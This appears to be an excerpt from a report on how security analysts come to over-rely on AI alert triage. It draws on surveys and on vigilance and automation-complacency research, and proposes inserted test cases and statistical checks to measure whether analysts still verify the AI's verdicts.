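Opinions about AI in security operations are mostly wary. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written on three Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Views on efficiency were mostly positive (54 posts positive, 10 negative), but views on reliability were mostly negative (3 positive, 55 negative). Only five posts described letting an AI carry out a whole response by itself. In one of these, a self-described security chief said the system isolated computers and disabled accounts.

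The posters also disagreed about how much work AI had saved them. One reported that the time needed to sort an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Nobody could check either claim, or whether the posters did the jobs they described. People who post on Reddit tend to be more enthusiastic about new technology than their colleagues.

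Nath and colleagues found that 27% of posts about adoption reported active use in the year to September 2024, rising to 58% the following year. The first figure is based on only 26 posts, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Of the adopted uses people described, 28% involved scripts and queries and 18% involved sorting and responding to alerts. This fits the eSentire logs, in which analysts mostly used AI for work they could easily check.

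The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys operations centres every year. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 practitioners. AI was a defined part of operations for 36%, and another 43% used it outside any defined workflow. Crowley warns that the second group relies on AI output without consistent validation, and that an analyst who trusts a bad tool is a greater risk than the tool. Crowley may well be right, but the published question covers only whether AI is part of the defined workflow, not whether people check its output. Someone who uses AI informally may still check every answer, and a formal workflow may let analysts approve output without checking it.

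In a separate survey of 536 practitioners, SANS Institute (2026) found that 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The increase probably reflects wider use rather than worse tools, since more people used them for serious work in 2026 and so had more chances to see them fail. The survey's author, quoted in OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, says practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. They may not be as cautious at the end of a long shift as they say they are.

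### How reliance drifts

An operator can rely on a system appropriately in its first month and badly a year later, even if the system hasn't changed. One cause is that people miss things they rarely see, and the clearest evidence for this comes from baggage screening. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

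In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could still tell targets from clutter when targets were rare, but demanded more evidence before reporting one, in effect raising their own action threshold. Urging them to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, and several attempts to shift their threshold failed. A short burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, did make people more willing to report targets, and they stayed more willing when targets became rare again.

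Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues repeated this in 2013 with 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The screeners detected a larger share of threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. They also did better on rare threats after the high-threat burst than before it. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Fatigue adds to the problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. Security analysts have no such limit, and the hospital group's attackers can time an attack for the end of the night shift.

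Long runs of correct advice make people check less. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people noticed nearly all the failures, so workload seems to matter as much as trust.

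Checking less after a long run of correct advice is partly sensible. If an AI has been right about one type of alert 300 times in a row, its error rate on that type is probably below 1%. But it is a mistake to be equally confident in its advice about an attack that looks nothing like those 300 alerts.

Loss of skill is the slowest of these changes and the hardest to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

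Nobody has published a comparable measurement for security analysts. Nath and colleagues point out that junior analysts learn by sorting routine alerts, the work that centres hand to AI, and that checking the AI requires the experience this work used to provide. The hospital group could have every analyst handle some alerts each week without the AI, and compare the share of attacks they catch with the 83% that analysts caught in the shadow run. This would keep their skills in use and show whether those skills were declining.

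### Inserting test cases

Airports test screeners on the job with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message tells her that the weapon was fictional, and if she doesn't, a message tells her that she missed it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and the airport gets a record of their performance.

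Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined such records in 2005 and recommended pooling results over many images before judging a screener. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and taking each image's difficulty into account, since a gun seen from the side is easier to spot than one seen end-on. The research on bursts doesn't establish how well projection works, because half the images in the bursts contained targets, while inserted weapons remain a small share of the bags.

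The hospital group can use the same method to test how much analysts rely on the AI. It takes 40 past attacks, updates the names and dates, and shows each with an AI verdict of "harmless". It spreads them over a month, among about 3,270 real flags. Analysts know that some alerts are tests but not which ones. As soon as an analyst decides, the system reveals the test and blocks any response, so that nobody isolates a laptop because of a test.

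Suppose analysts accept the wrong verdict in 12 of the 40 cases, or 30%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which here runs from about 18% to 45%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so 40 versions of the same attack wouldn't do.

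A manager who set a limit of 10% in advance can conclude that the analysts exceed it, but if she set it at 25%, she can't tell. If the AI wrongly calls one real attack a day harmless, analysts who accept 30% of such verdicts cost the group about €15,000 a day, with a range of roughly €9,000 to €23,000 based on the interval. Even €9,000 a day would pay for a lot of extra checking.

She can't use the result to rank her staff. If ten analysts saw four cases each, an analyst whose true rate was 30% would accept none about a quarter of the time, and two or more about a third of the time. A result of 6 of 40 next month wouldn't be good evidence of improvement either, because a fall that size could easily be luck. With 160 cases and the same 30%, the interval would narrow to between 23% and 38%.

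The 30% figure also applies only to attacks like the ones the group inserted, with errors like the ones it invented. An analyst could score perfectly by rejecting every "harmless" verdict, so the group should also insert cases with correct advice.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

An override occurs when the analyst's final verdict differs from the AI's. Override rates are easy to collect, but the table shows why a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean the system is improving, though managers may take it as proof. In January, the AI is wrong in 300 of 3,000 verdicts, and analysts override 70% of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the correct ones. By June, either the AI has improved or the analysts have started checking less.

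| | January | June, better AI | June, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts | 300 | 120 | 300 |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 210 | 84 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts overridden | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Override rate | 8.8% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 90 | 36 | 210 |

The override rate is almost the same in both versions of June, but analysts let through nearly six times as many errors in the second. Inserted cases would reveal the difference. Analysts would still accept about 12 of 40 wrong verdicts if the AI had improved, and about 28 if they had stopped checking. (A third possibility is that June's alerts were simply easier, so the group should compare similar types of alert.)

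The centre's ordinary records could make the problem worse by overstating the AI's accuracy. If the group treats its analysts' final verdicts as the truth, every AI error they accept counts as a correct answer. In the last column, the AI's recorded accuracy rises from 91.2% to 95.2%, although its actual accuracy is still 90%. Recall and calibration calculated from those records would also tend to look better.

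The group therefore needs answers that don't depend on the AI. To measure recall, it can stage attacks and count separately how many the detector flags and how many the analysts stop. To check calibration, analysts can investigate a random sample of alerts near each action threshold without seeing the AI's score or verdict. The sample must be large when the threshold is low. Of 1,000 alerts scored at 1.5%, about 15 should be real attacks, and finding only 5 would strongly suggest that the scores have become too high.

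Reading the measures together helps to locate a fault. If the detector flags fewer staged attacks while analysts handle the inserted cases as well as before, the problem is probably an update or a new method of attack, and the group should restore the detector's previous version or retrain it. If the scores no longer match the share of alerts that are real attacks but the detector still ranks alerts well, recalibration may be enough. If overrides rise, the group should talk to the analysts, who may have learned something about the network that is missing from the AI's data.

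If the detector is stable but analysts are accepting more of its wrong advice, moving the system back from automatic action to action with approval would add little protection, because the same analysts would approve its mistakes. The group should return the system to advice only, ask analysts for their own judgement before showing them the system's verdict, and give each analyst fewer alerts until the inserted cases show that they are checking the advice again.
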